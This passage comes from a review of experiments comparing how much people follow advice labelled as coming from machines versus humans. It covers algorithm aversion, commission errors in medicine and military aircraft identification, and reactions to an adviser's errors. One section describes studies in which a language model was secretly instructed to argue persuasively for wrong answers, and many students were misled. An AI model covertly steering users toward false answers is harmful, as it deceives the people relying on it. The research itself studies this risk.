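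The dermatologists' result is less precise than the near-identical percentages make it look. If the published margin is a standard error, the machine label could have reduced the odds that a doctor would change an answer by almost two-thirds, or nearly quadrupled them. The human adviser was also a stranger, whereas doctors normally consult colleagues they know.

### The 2026 re-plot

In 2026, Kovach and colleagues went back to the four lay tasks. They plotted people's beliefs after the advice against their beliefs before it, separately for each label and for stronger and weaker advice. The patterns were similar under both labels, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

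Their re-plot is compatible with the differences in the table. If everyone who changes an answer in the painting task gives the advice a weight of 0.5, the average weight over all responses is 0.26 with the AI label and 0.23 with the human label. A gap of 0.03 is hard to see on a graph of averages, and combining the tasks would shrink it further because the sarcasm result is in the opposite direction. The re-plot is good evidence against a large general label effect in these data, but it does not rule out small effects that differ in direction between tasks.

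### Do people defer to machines?

A weight of 1 would mean complete deference, and the average participant in these experiments was far below that. Logg and colleagues give the usual weight on human advice as 0.30 to 0.35, slightly above Himmelstein and Budescu's range. In the table of Logg's results, the human label produced weights of 0.21 to 0.35, which are ordinary or a little low, and the algorithm label raised them to between 0.34 and 0.50.

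Even the highest of these weights is no more than people should give to one randomly chosen person who is as accurate as they are, and the best weight for this advice was much higher. In the experiment with a pool of 314 people, participants knew that the algorithm used all 314 estimates. A participant's own guess is about as accurate as any one of those, so the best weight on the algorithm's advice was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. The best weight on one person's advice was 0.5, and they gave it 0.24. So participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but still underused it more, by 0.66 compared with 0.26.

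People underweight advice partly because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and partly because they overrate their own judgment. Neither cause depends on the adviser being a machine. Kovach and colleagues found a similar tendency in their photograph task, which offered only AI advice. In the Bayesian model they fitted, people gave the recommendation about half the weight its accuracy justified, although other models described people's behaviour better. They also cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

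On average, people in these experiments discounted advice from machines less than advice from other people. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg's data and found that the algorithm label made more participants adopt the advice outright. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that the label affects whether people use advice more than it affects how far they move toward it. A small rise in the average weight given to advice could therefore come from a minority who stop using their own judgment, and these people are most at risk when the advice is wrong.

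### Advice from a human and a machine together

If people distrust algorithms, adding a human to the process might reassure them. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested this in two preregistered studies, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. They gave participants identical advice and said it came from a human, an algorithm or a combination of the two. Participants also received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, since imperfect performance is supposed to trigger algorithm aversion.

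People showed no aversion to algorithms and discounted advice less if they thought an algorithm had produced at least part of it. They gave hybrid advice from a human and an algorithm no more weight than purely algorithmic advice. This held for several ways of describing the combination. Adding a human therefore did not increase the algorithm's influence, at least among people who were not already averse to algorithms. The result comes from a conference abstract that gives no average weights, so the size of the effect is difficult to compare with that in earlier experiments.

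### Explaining the conflict

The choice of human adviser explains much of the disagreement. Önkal and colleagues used an expert and found aversion, whereas Logg, Bogert and their colleagues used ordinary people and found appreciation. Hou and Jung produced the same reversal by changing only the descriptions of their advisers. Logg's last experiment is a partial exception. Some of its human advice came from practised tournament forecasters, but online workers still gave more weight to the algorithm over the four tasks. The forecasters may not have seemed like experts, though, because participants read only that thousands of people around the world took part in the tournament.

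The human adviser can't be the whole explanation, because Vodrahalli and colleagues described their human and AI advisers in the same way for every task and the label effect still reversed on the sarcasm task. People's beliefs about what machines are good at must also matter. Someone may think that a formula can judge a person's weight but that a stock price depends on news and rumours that only an expert would understand.

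The recipient's expertise explains the difference between Logg's result and Önkal's less well. The security professionals discounted advice under both labels, and the dermatologists treated the two labels alike. Expertise therefore seems to shrink the label effect, but it would have to reverse the effect to explain the difference.

Difficulty is no better as an explanation. Hard problems favoured the algorithm in Bogert's experiments, but stock prices, which are notoriously hard to forecast, did not. The evidence on difficulty is also inconsistent. Logg and colleagues found that people who thought the body-weight task was harder gave neither adviser more weight, and Bogert and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. In the crowd pictures, difficulty also changed how useful another person's opinion would seem. Nobody can count 5,000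 people at a glance the way they can count 15, so participants may have expected others to be guessing as blindly as they were.

Some other studies differ in how much experience participants had with the adviser. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the best-known experiments on aversion, including those of Prahl and Van Swol, relied on algorithms willingly until they saw them err. In a 2024 preprint, Logg and Schlund attribute the conflicting results to the difference between hypothetical and real judgments. People might say that they would prefer a human adviser, yet follow the algorithm when they have a question to answer. That could explain aversion in studies based on imagined scenarios, but Önkal's participants were revising forecasts they had actually made.

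## Who follows wrong advice: experiments on commission errors

Most of the advice in the estimation experiments was good, so people who gave the machine more weight usually did better. To test whether a machine label also leads people into error, researchers have to make some of the advice wrong and vary the label. Even an ideal user repeats some of an adviser's errors, so the error rate under one label is hard to interpret without the rate under the other.

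### Chest X-rays with wrong diagnoses

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight patient cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case had a chest X-ray, a short history and a proposed diagnosis with supporting findings. Human experts had prepared all the advice. Each physician saw six accurate diagnoses and two plausible but wrong ones. Some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the adviser's record was "on par with experts in the field", which removes much of the difference in claimed expertise that complicates other label experiments.

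After each case, physicians rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher under the human label (standard error 0.15). Among the other physicians, the difference was 0.22 points (standard error 0.16), which is not significant. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the two differences are only 0.31 points apart, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the radiologists may not have been any more averse than the other physicians.

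The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses themselves (p = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the other physicians). It also didn't significantly change how much wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.39 and 0.11). The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points.

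When the proposed diagnosis was wrong, physicians were marked correct if they disagreed with it, whatever alternative they offered. The score on these cases therefore directly counts commission errors, but it can overstate diagnostic skill. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 28% accepted both and 44% accepted one, an error rate of about 50% across the two labels. The other physicians accepted wrong diagnoses about 62% of the time.

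Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but there is no sign that this made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. The ratings also covered more than the case at hand, so a radiologist who would rather consult Dr. Johnson next time could still find the AI's diagnosis of this X-ray plausible.

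Gaube and colleagues attribute the errors to anchoring and to a tendency to look for features that confirm a suggestion, both of which can also occur with human advice. The advice was on the screen from the start, whereas doctors usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves. It is less clear how much harm the advice did, because no group diagnosed the same patients without it. Two of the cases involved abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where physicians often overlook them, and some physicians would have missed these anyway.

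### Predictions that fit a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public administration with three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert. The second experiment and the third, which was done with civil servants, gave the same result.

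The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both the expert's and the algorithm's predictions, with no significant difference between the two. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these participants were more alert to the danger because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

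Selective adherence can come from a participant's prior beliefs about the teacher, without any special attitude to the adviser. Suppose she thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, whoever the teacher is. If she starts with a 30% suspicion that a teacher performs poorly, a negative prediction should raise it to 63%. If a stereotype makes her start at 50% for a minority teacher, the same prediction should raise it to 80%. The stereotype changes her initial suspicion but not her trust in the adviser, which would explain why the source label made little difference.

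Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach built their hiring study on this work. They describe the Dutch result as greater reliance on automation when an algorithm gave negative feedback about someone from a minority. This is correct but omits that the human expert's predictions had much the same effect.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 participants pre-select applicants for two jobs, using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm and that participants could edit. One group saw scores that were biased against some applicants, and the other saw unbiased scores. About 60% of the group with biased scores did not report the bias even when asked directly. That group made more changes to the scores than the other group did. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach interpret this as lower reliance on a biased algorithm, but it may only mean that biased scores needed more correcting.

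People with a more negative attitude toward the applicants in question were more likely to miss the bias, as selective adherence predicts. But nobody in the hiring study received the same biased scores from a human recruiter. Participants might have missed a recruiter's bias just as often, or more often if they expected algorithms to discriminate and recruiters to be fair.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The finding counts against blind deference to AI, since officers who deferred blindly would also have followed recommendations that contradicted their intuition. *‘Just like I thought’* also lacks a comparison with human advice, so it does not show how officers would have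 treated a fellow officer who confirmed or contradicted their intuition.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with both labels. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" made a recommendation after they answered, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

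People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was fully trained, they switched most often for the human analyst, and when it was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. This resembles Madhavan's luggage experiment, in which people preferred the machine when both advisers were novices but not when both were experts. The reversal must be small, though. For it to occur, full training must have increased switching more for the human than for the AI, but in the regressions the increase was 1.6 points for the human and 1.7 for the AI.

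The overall regression in the same analysis gives the AI condition a coefficient of 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points of additional switching. This doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the regression compares the AI rounds with all the others, including about 10,000 rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. If people switched in 23% of rounds under either label, the rate over the human and no-advice rounds together would be about 18%, and the AI would seem to add nearly 5 points even though the label had no effect.

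The main measure, switching, also combines commission errors with useful corrections.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had also attended university.

| Group | Switched, human label | Switched, AI label |
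|---|---|---|
| General public, 25 or younger | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| West Point cadets | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Neither difference between the labels is significant. Kahn and colleagues report significant differences between conditions in the full public sample, which included all ages and levels of education. (The article's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high, 23% and 14%, so the rates in the table are probably based on a different count of rounds.) The adviser's training mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was fully trained and 4.6% when it was not, a significant difference.

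Kahn and colleagues also counted cases of "automation bias", but only for advice labelled as AI. They counted how often people switched to a wrong recommendation in the easier rounds. Members of the general public did so in 9% of 1,592 rounds. Overall, the same people switched almost as often when the advice was labelled as a human analyst's, so the rate for the analyst's wrong advice might well have been close to 9% too.

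The cadets' lower switching rates do not necessarily show better judgment about AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the general public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released.

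### Experiments that have only an AI label

The most striking figures on commission errors come from experiments that did not label any advice as human. Sánchez reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. The very experienced radiologists were right in 82.3% of cases when the purported AI was right and in 45.5% when it was wrong, a difference of about 37 points.

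The fall in mammography is the difference between radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, so part of it reflects the help they got from right ones. How much of the rest comes from the machine label is unknown. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists scored about 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and labeling the advice as human did not detectably reduce the gap. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but a fall as large as the one in mammography does not require unusual deference to machines. The machine label could even have made the fall smaller, if the radiologists were warier of a new AI product than they would have been of a respected colleague.

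The same limit applies to trials in which physicians use language models. According to Sánchez, one randomized trial found that erroneous advice from a model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. This may be the trial that van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites as a clear demonstration of automation bias. The trial is good evidence that the training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but no group saw the same errors presented as a colleague's opinion. Sánchez treats trials that lack the comparison needed for an inference as no more than a signal.

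Another trial in Sánchez's review suggests disuse of machine advice. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have scored higher if they had adopted more of the model's answers. But the trial did not include an equally good human consultant, whose advice they might also have neglected.

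Experiments that use only AI advice can still be useful for studying questions that do not depend on the label. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. The volunteers completed 150 trials, at first alone and then with one of three simulated assistants, which were equally accurate but made different errors. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject many of an assistant's false reports of stalls. They became more accurate with an assistant that made more of these errors but missed fewer real stalls.

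The volunteers' skill also mattered. The most skilled could generally tell when to follow the assistant. Novices improved but remained less accurate than the assistant. Its effect varied most among people about as accurate as it was, helping some and hurting others. So the number of commission errors depends partly on whether users can catch the adviser's errors. Researchers can show this by comparing one AI with another.

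A comparison between AIs cannot show that people favour machines over humans, and treating different terms as synonyms can obscure this. Inkpen and colleagues write that algorithm appreciation is "also known as automation bias", but only algorithm appreciation requires a comparison with human advice.

Inkpen and colleagues cite Dijkstra's 1990s work on expert systems for the finding that people think algorithmic systems are more objective and rational than humans. This finding compares machines with people, but it concerns beliefs, not errors. In 1999 Dijkstra studied users' agreement with incorrect expert systems. Even a high rate of agreement can show a label effect only when compared with the rate among people who get the same wrong advice from a human.

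### When a missing label effect is informative

The label had no significant effect on decisions in the experiments on X-rays and teachers, or among the cadets and young adults who identified aircraft. "Not significant" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to detect it. The standard error of the difference between two error rates helps to tell these apart:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

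Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates under the two labels, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of decisions. The 138 radiologists in Gaube's experiment made 276 decisions about wrong diagnoses, roughly 138 under each label. With error rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus about 12 points.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. If the machine label added 10 percentage points to the radiologists' error rate, an experiment of this size would detect the increase only about 4 times in 10. It would reach the usual target of 80% power only if the label added about 17 points.

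Gaube's null result is still fairly strong evidence against the view that radiologists follow wrong advice mainly because a machine gave it. If deference to machines explained half of the 40-point gap between right and wrong advice, the label would have to add 20 points, and the experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large. The result is weak evidence against an effect of 5 or 10 points.

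Before claiming that two labels are equivalent, researchers should choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They can base it on the consequences of errors. If an adviser is wrong in one case out of 20, a label that adds 10 percentage points to the error rate in those cases causes one additional error in every 200 cases. A hospital might accept that for minor injuries but not for cancer. The usual equivalence test then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The following invented results use a margin of 5 points in either direction.

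| Errors, machine label | Errors, human label | Decisions per label | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 100 | −9.6 to +13.6 | Undecided |
| 51% | 50% | 2,000 | −1.6 to +3.6 | Equivalent |
| 52.5% | 50% | 5,000 | +0.9 to +4.1 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| 54% | 50% | 2,000 | +1.4 to +6.6 | A real difference that may matter |

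Neither result in the top two rows is statistically significant, but only the second supports the claim that the label makes no important difference. If the true difference is zero and error rates are near 50%, a researcher needs about 1,700 independent decisions per label for an 80% chance of showing that the error rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. Repeated decisions by the same person provide less information than independent ones, because people who accept one wrong diagnosis are more likely to accept another.

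A fixed margin can be too generous when the behaviour is rare. The cadets' switching rates were 6.5% and 6.1%, and at face value the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −2 to +2.5 points. An increase of 2.5 points on a base of 6.1% would mean about 40% more switching, so the interval is less precise than it sounds.

Claims about selective adherence require much larger samples than claims about an overall label effect. To test whether a stereotype influences people more through an algorithm's advice than through an expert's, researchers have to compare two differences. With the same number of participants, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of a simple difference between labels, so they need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. In the second Dutch experiment, the lack of a significant difference in selective adherence between algorithmic and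 expert advice is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of an overall label effect.

Besides a large enough sample, these experiments need participants who notice the label, because those who overlook it cannot respond to it. The radiologists rated the same advice differently under the two labels, so they must have noticed who was supposed to have given it. The other physicians' ratings do not show whether they noticed. The advice must also be neither so obviously wrong that everyone rejects it nor so convincing that everyone accepts it, because in both cases the label cannot affect how many people follow it.

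Finally, if a machine label makes some people more trusting and others more suspicious, these reactions may cancel out and leave the average error rate unchanged. Researchers can check for this by comparing how much people differ under each label. In Gaube's experiment, where each physician received two wrong diagnoses, such a label would increase the share who accepted both and the share who rejected both.

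## What people do after they have seen the adviser err

People usually take advice from the same source many times, so one error can change how they treat all its later advice. A common view is that people forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. Testing this view means measuring a change in reliance, which takes more than the two groups of an ordinary label experiment.

The researcher needs four groups of participants. Two groups see an adviser err, with the adviser labelled human in one group and machine in the other. The other two see the same labels on an adviser that makes no errors. These error-free groups show how much reliance would have changed anyway, as people tired or grew surer of their own answers. The errors must be the same size under both labels, come at the same point and be equally easy to notice. Otherwise, people may react more harshly to the machine only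 because its errors were worse.

The researcher also has to measure reliance before and after the error, because a steeper fall in reliance is a different result from a lower final level. In these invented figures, the weight people give to advice falls twice as much after an error by either machine as after an error by the human.

| Adviser | Weight of advice before the error | Weight after the error | Fall |
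|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Machine that starts higher | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine that starts level | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The machine that starts with more weight than the human still has more after its error, so people continue to show algorithm appreciation. Only the machine that starts level with the human ends up with less. A researcher who reported only the drops in weight would call both reactions harsh, and one who measured weight only after the error would miss both drops. The starting weight also limits the drop, because an adviser with a weight of 0.15 can't lose 0.20 on a scale that ends at zero.

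### Watching a model and a person make forecasts

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the idea that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. In its experiments, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

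The group that saw no forecasts provides a baseline for how willing people are to rely on the model, so the experiments show that watching a machine err makes people less willing to rely on it. They are weaker evidence that people forgive humans more, because the human and the model differed in more than the label. In most of the experiments, the human forecaster was the participant, whose choice could reflect the overconfidence that Logg and colleagues suspected in such studies, or a hope of doing better next time.

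One of the experiments offered another participant's forecasts instead, which removes that problem. But the participant and the model still made different forecasts, and so different errors. The model's errors were smaller on average, so unequal accuracy can't explain why people abandoned it. The pattern of errors might explain it, if people judge a forecaster by its oddest miss rather than its average error.

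Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, compared human and automated advisers in a forecasting task. People showed no general preference for the human, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one. This larger drop doesn't imply that the automated adviser ended up with less influence than it deserved, or than a human would have had in a different task.

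### When a new adviser takes over

In *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation in communication research, Prahl (2018) went on to study what happens when one adviser replaces another. Online workers made 20 forecasts about running a hospital's operating rooms, such as what share of next month's gloves should be in small sizes. Their adviser was either a program called OptiLytics, with ten years of relevant data, or a doctor called Logan Girard, with ten years of relevant experience. After ten forecasts, a new adviser of the same or the other kind took over. The analysis covers 308 people.

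The design solves the problem of unequal errors because software made each piece of advice better or worse than the participant's own first forecast by a fixed percentage. The new adviser gave good advice on its first five forecasts and bad advice on the sixth and eighth. After every forecast, participants saw their own error and the adviser's. Prahl compared the weight people gave to advice just after the first bad forecast with the average over the six forecasts before it.

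| New adviser | Previous adviser | Fall in weight after the first bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Doctor | 0.27 |
| Program | Another program | 0.11 |
| Doctor | Program | 0.08 |
| Doctor | Another doctor | 0.20 |

After an error, people reduced the weight they gave to advice much more for a program that had replaced a doctor than for a doctor who had replaced a program, which fits the common view. But when the adviser had replaced another of the same kind, the weight fell more for the doctor than for the program. Prahl did not test that difference of 0.09, and it may be due to chance, because the published spread of the data suggests a standard error of about 0.06. Averaged over both kinds of predecessor, the weight fell by 0.19 for programs and 0.14 for doctors, a difference also too small to show which fell more. In these data, the effect of an error depended at least as much on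 the adviser's predecessor as on whether the adviser was a doctor or a program.

Prahl explains the pattern as a contrast effect. People who have just worked with a fallible doctor are more aware of a program's supposed perfection, so its error disappoints them more. Initial reactions were consistent with this, as over the first three forecasts people gave a weight of 0.54 to a program that had replaced a doctor and 0.44 to a doctor who had replaced a program.

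The program's weight partly recovered soon after the steep fall. The published averages imply that the weight on a program that had replaced a doctor went from about 0.61 over its first six forecasts to 0.47 over its last four. The weight on a program that had replaced another program went from 0.52 to 0.44. On the single forecast after the error, the program that had replaced a doctor had the lower weight, at about 0.33 against 0.40, but over the last four forecasts its weight was slightly higher. Its penalty relative to the other program therefore lasted roughly one forecast, although it soon made another error.

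No group kept the same adviser throughout or had one that never erred. The first ten forecasts had also included bad advice at the same points, so everyone had seen an adviser err before getting a new one. People who switched from one program to another had already learned that such programs make mistakes.

In another study in the dissertation, Prahl tested whether the kind of task matters, expecting people to prefer human advice when a problem has no demonstrably correct answer. He showed some participants the same graphs with a humanitarian story, in which they divided food between two refugee camps and their errors appeared as deaths instead of dollars. In the first ten forecasts, people in the hospital task gave the doctor slightly more weight than the program (0.54 against 0.50), while those in the humanitarian task treated the two alike, which is roughly the reverse of what he predicted.

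The study is a weak test of whether it matters that answers can be checked, because participants in both versions learned after each forecast exactly how wrong they had been. Agreement that the task had "no right answers" was only slightly higher for the humanitarian version (2.6 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale). The versions differed mainly in what was at stake. The results also concern average use and opinions of the adviser, so they don't show whether a machine's error puts people off it more in one kind of task than in the other.

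### One bad day at a lemonade stand

A game played for real money shows most clearly the difference between how much people rely on an adviser and how far that reliance falls after an error. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), online workers ran a lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day they saw a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after they had chosen, and they could switch to it or keep their own. One group of 84 people read "the human advisor recommendation is", and another group of 104 read "the algorithm recommendation is".

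The advice followed the same rule under both labels. From day 3 to day 6, it exactly matched the demand that followed. On day 7, the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended ten cups, the maximum, but nobody bought any. The recommended numbers differed between players because each had different random weather and demand, but random assignment should even this out. The game also introduced the human as an expert in running lemonade stands and gave the algorithm no credentials, so the labels differed in more than human versus machine.

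At the start, 56% of people took the human's advice and 57.7% took the algorithm's. By day 7, after four perfect recommendations, the share taking the algorithm's advice was 16.3 percentage points higher than the share taking the human's. The day after the failure, 56% took the human's advice and 54% took the algorithm's.

Ben David and colleagues report that the failure cut adoption of the algorithm's advice by 41%, which implies that about 91% of people had taken it on day 7, compared with about 75% for the human. Adoption therefore fell by about 37 percentage points for the algorithm and 19 for the human. They did not test the difference between these falls, but it is about twice its standard error even if we cautiously assume that each day's figures came from different people. People probably reacted more sharply to the algorithm's failure, but they ended up trusting it about as much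 as the human, and about as much as they had at the start.

Ben David and colleagues conclude that their participants showed no algorithm aversion. Adoption fell twice as much for the algorithm as for the human after the error, so a study that reported only the falls could have concluded that people punish algorithms more harshly. By day 10, however, 65% were taking the algorithm's advice and 58% the human's, a difference that was not significant. On day 11, players could let the adviser decide for them without seeing its recommendation, and adoption across all groups rose to 94%. People were willing to hand over the decision four days after the failure, although low stakes and the wish to save effort must have contributed to this.

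The adviser's error was also unusually easy to excuse. The forecast was for sun, so most players would have made many cups without any advice, and the error added little to what they would have lost anyway. It may have seemed serious only because the adviser had until then predicted demand perfectly, even on days when the weather forecast was wrong.

Other experiments, including the X-ray study by Rieger and colleagues, found that people treat machines no more harshly than humans after an error. Prahl cites 2016 work by de Visser and colleagues in which making automation more humanlike could help trust recover after bad advice as much as it did with a human adviser.

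### Feedback decides whether people notice

Participants in the forecasting task and the lemonade game found out immediately when the advice was wrong, but people who ask a chatbot about a historical fact or a diet may never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested how much this difference matters, with a large language model as the adviser.

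Students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of them with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student changed answers.

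In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each of four conversations. The model then persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right to believe a fifth claim, compared with 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which left out the feedback, the model's earlier accuracy made almost no difference, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

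The student had been unsure about the fifth question in those experiments. The third experiment made persuasion harder by using a question the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded made a commission error. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback to their 420 students and gave some of them a hint that contained the answer but no argument, instead of a conversation.

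| Form of advice | Feedback | Persuaded after four correct answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the unhelpful model. Without it, the model's record made no significant difference. An adviser's good record is a sound reason to follow it, but it also makes the first serious error more dangerous. When the model misled students after feedback had confirmed it was right four times, 67% made commission errors, compared with 38% of those who had received no confirmation.

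Students without feedback noticed some of the model's mistakes, but disagreeing with it on one question evidently did not teach them to doubt its next answer. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed it just as much. In the third, they resisted false arguments more often than true ones during the first four conversations, but did not carry that resistance over to the fifth.

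Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could sometimes learn who was reliable without feedback. The tasks were too different from those with machine advisers to show that people detect human error more easily than machine error. In one of the earlier studies, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date is easier to recognise than a wrong choice between two answers. Jones and colleagues also suggest that a fluent model can make an implausible answer sound plausible. Fluency can't be the whole reason, because students without feedback learned nothing from the bare hints either.

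None of these three experiments had a human adviser, so they don't measure the effect of the label. They do show that any experiment on forgiveness has to let participants tell when the adviser was wrong, because otherwise a finding that they forgave the adviser is meaningless.

### Hidden sources and different conversations

Jones and colleagues added human advisers in a fourth experiment, with online participants who received feedback. Some participants discussed the questions with a newer language model, GPT-5, and others with a fellow participant who had the same instructions as the model to argue for an assigned answer. The researchers called both "an advisor". This reverses the usual label experiment, because the description was the same and the advice differed.

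On the final question, the model persuaded 90% of people after it had argued for the right answer four times, and 55% after it had done so twice. The human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same two conditions. A good record helped the model significantly more than it helped the humans.

The difference between people's first and last conversations in the half-right groups roughly shows the size of the fall. The table lists it alongside the fall in the lemonade game, where the figures from before the failure are estimates.

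| Experiment | Adviser | Followed before errors | Followed after errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben David and colleagues, same advice rule | Human label | 75% | 56% | 19 points |
| | Algorithm label | 91% | 54% | 37 points |
| Jones and colleagues, different advice | Human | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| | Language model | 74% | 55% | 19 points |

In both experiments, the machine adviser started higher than the human, dropped more after errors, and ended near the human's level. The similarity is suggestive, but the two results may have different causes. The label was almost the only thing that could have produced the difference between advisers in the lemonade game, whereas in the conversations, what the advisers wrote could have produced all of it.

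The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and contained far more mathematics. Even when the assigned answer was correct, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, and the model in about 5%. One human wrote that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. A person who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky and give him little credit.

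Hiding the source also didn't stop people from forming beliefs about it. Of the people who had talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, probably from its speed and fluency. They could therefore have been responding to the quality of the arguments, to the knowledge that a machine was making them, or to both. The comparison is good evidence on the practical question of what happens when a language model replaces an untrained person, but it can't show how people would have responded to the same words under the other label.

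Among the people with human advisers, 53% thought that their adviser was an AI. They and the rest were persuaded at similar rates, 51% and 47%. This is weak evidence, because these beliefs were not randomly assigned and people stated them only after the conversations. With 123 people, the comparison could also easily have missed a real difference of 15 points. A proper test would show new participants saved conversations from humans and from the model, each kind under both labels. Participants would not talk with an adviser live, but the test could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the source.

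### Why an error might cost a machine more

Prahl relies on expectancy violations theory, which comes from research on conversation. According to this theory, people react more strongly to behaviour that contradicts their expectations than to behaviour that confirms them. For machines, it makes the same prediction as the perfect automation schema.

The lemonade game supports the idea that expectations matter, but not that people hold them before they see any advice. On the first day of advice, the algorithm was no more popular than the human. People came to expect perfection only after seeing four perfect recommendations, and they then reacted sharply to an error. Telling other players that the algorithm was 90 percent certain reduced the later drop in adoption from 41% to 21%, as the theory would predict. But describing the data the algorithm used, without mentioning accuracy, reduced the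 drop to 16%. Players may have forgiven an algorithm more easily when they knew something about it, whatever they expected of its accuracy. The experiment had no human adviser with a similar description, so the benefit may not be limited to machines.

Prahl's like-for-like results are harder to reconcile with the theory. It predicts that people who have seen one adviser fail will expect less of the next one of the same kind, and so react mildly to its error. People did react mildly when a second program erred, but they reacted strongly when a second doctor did.

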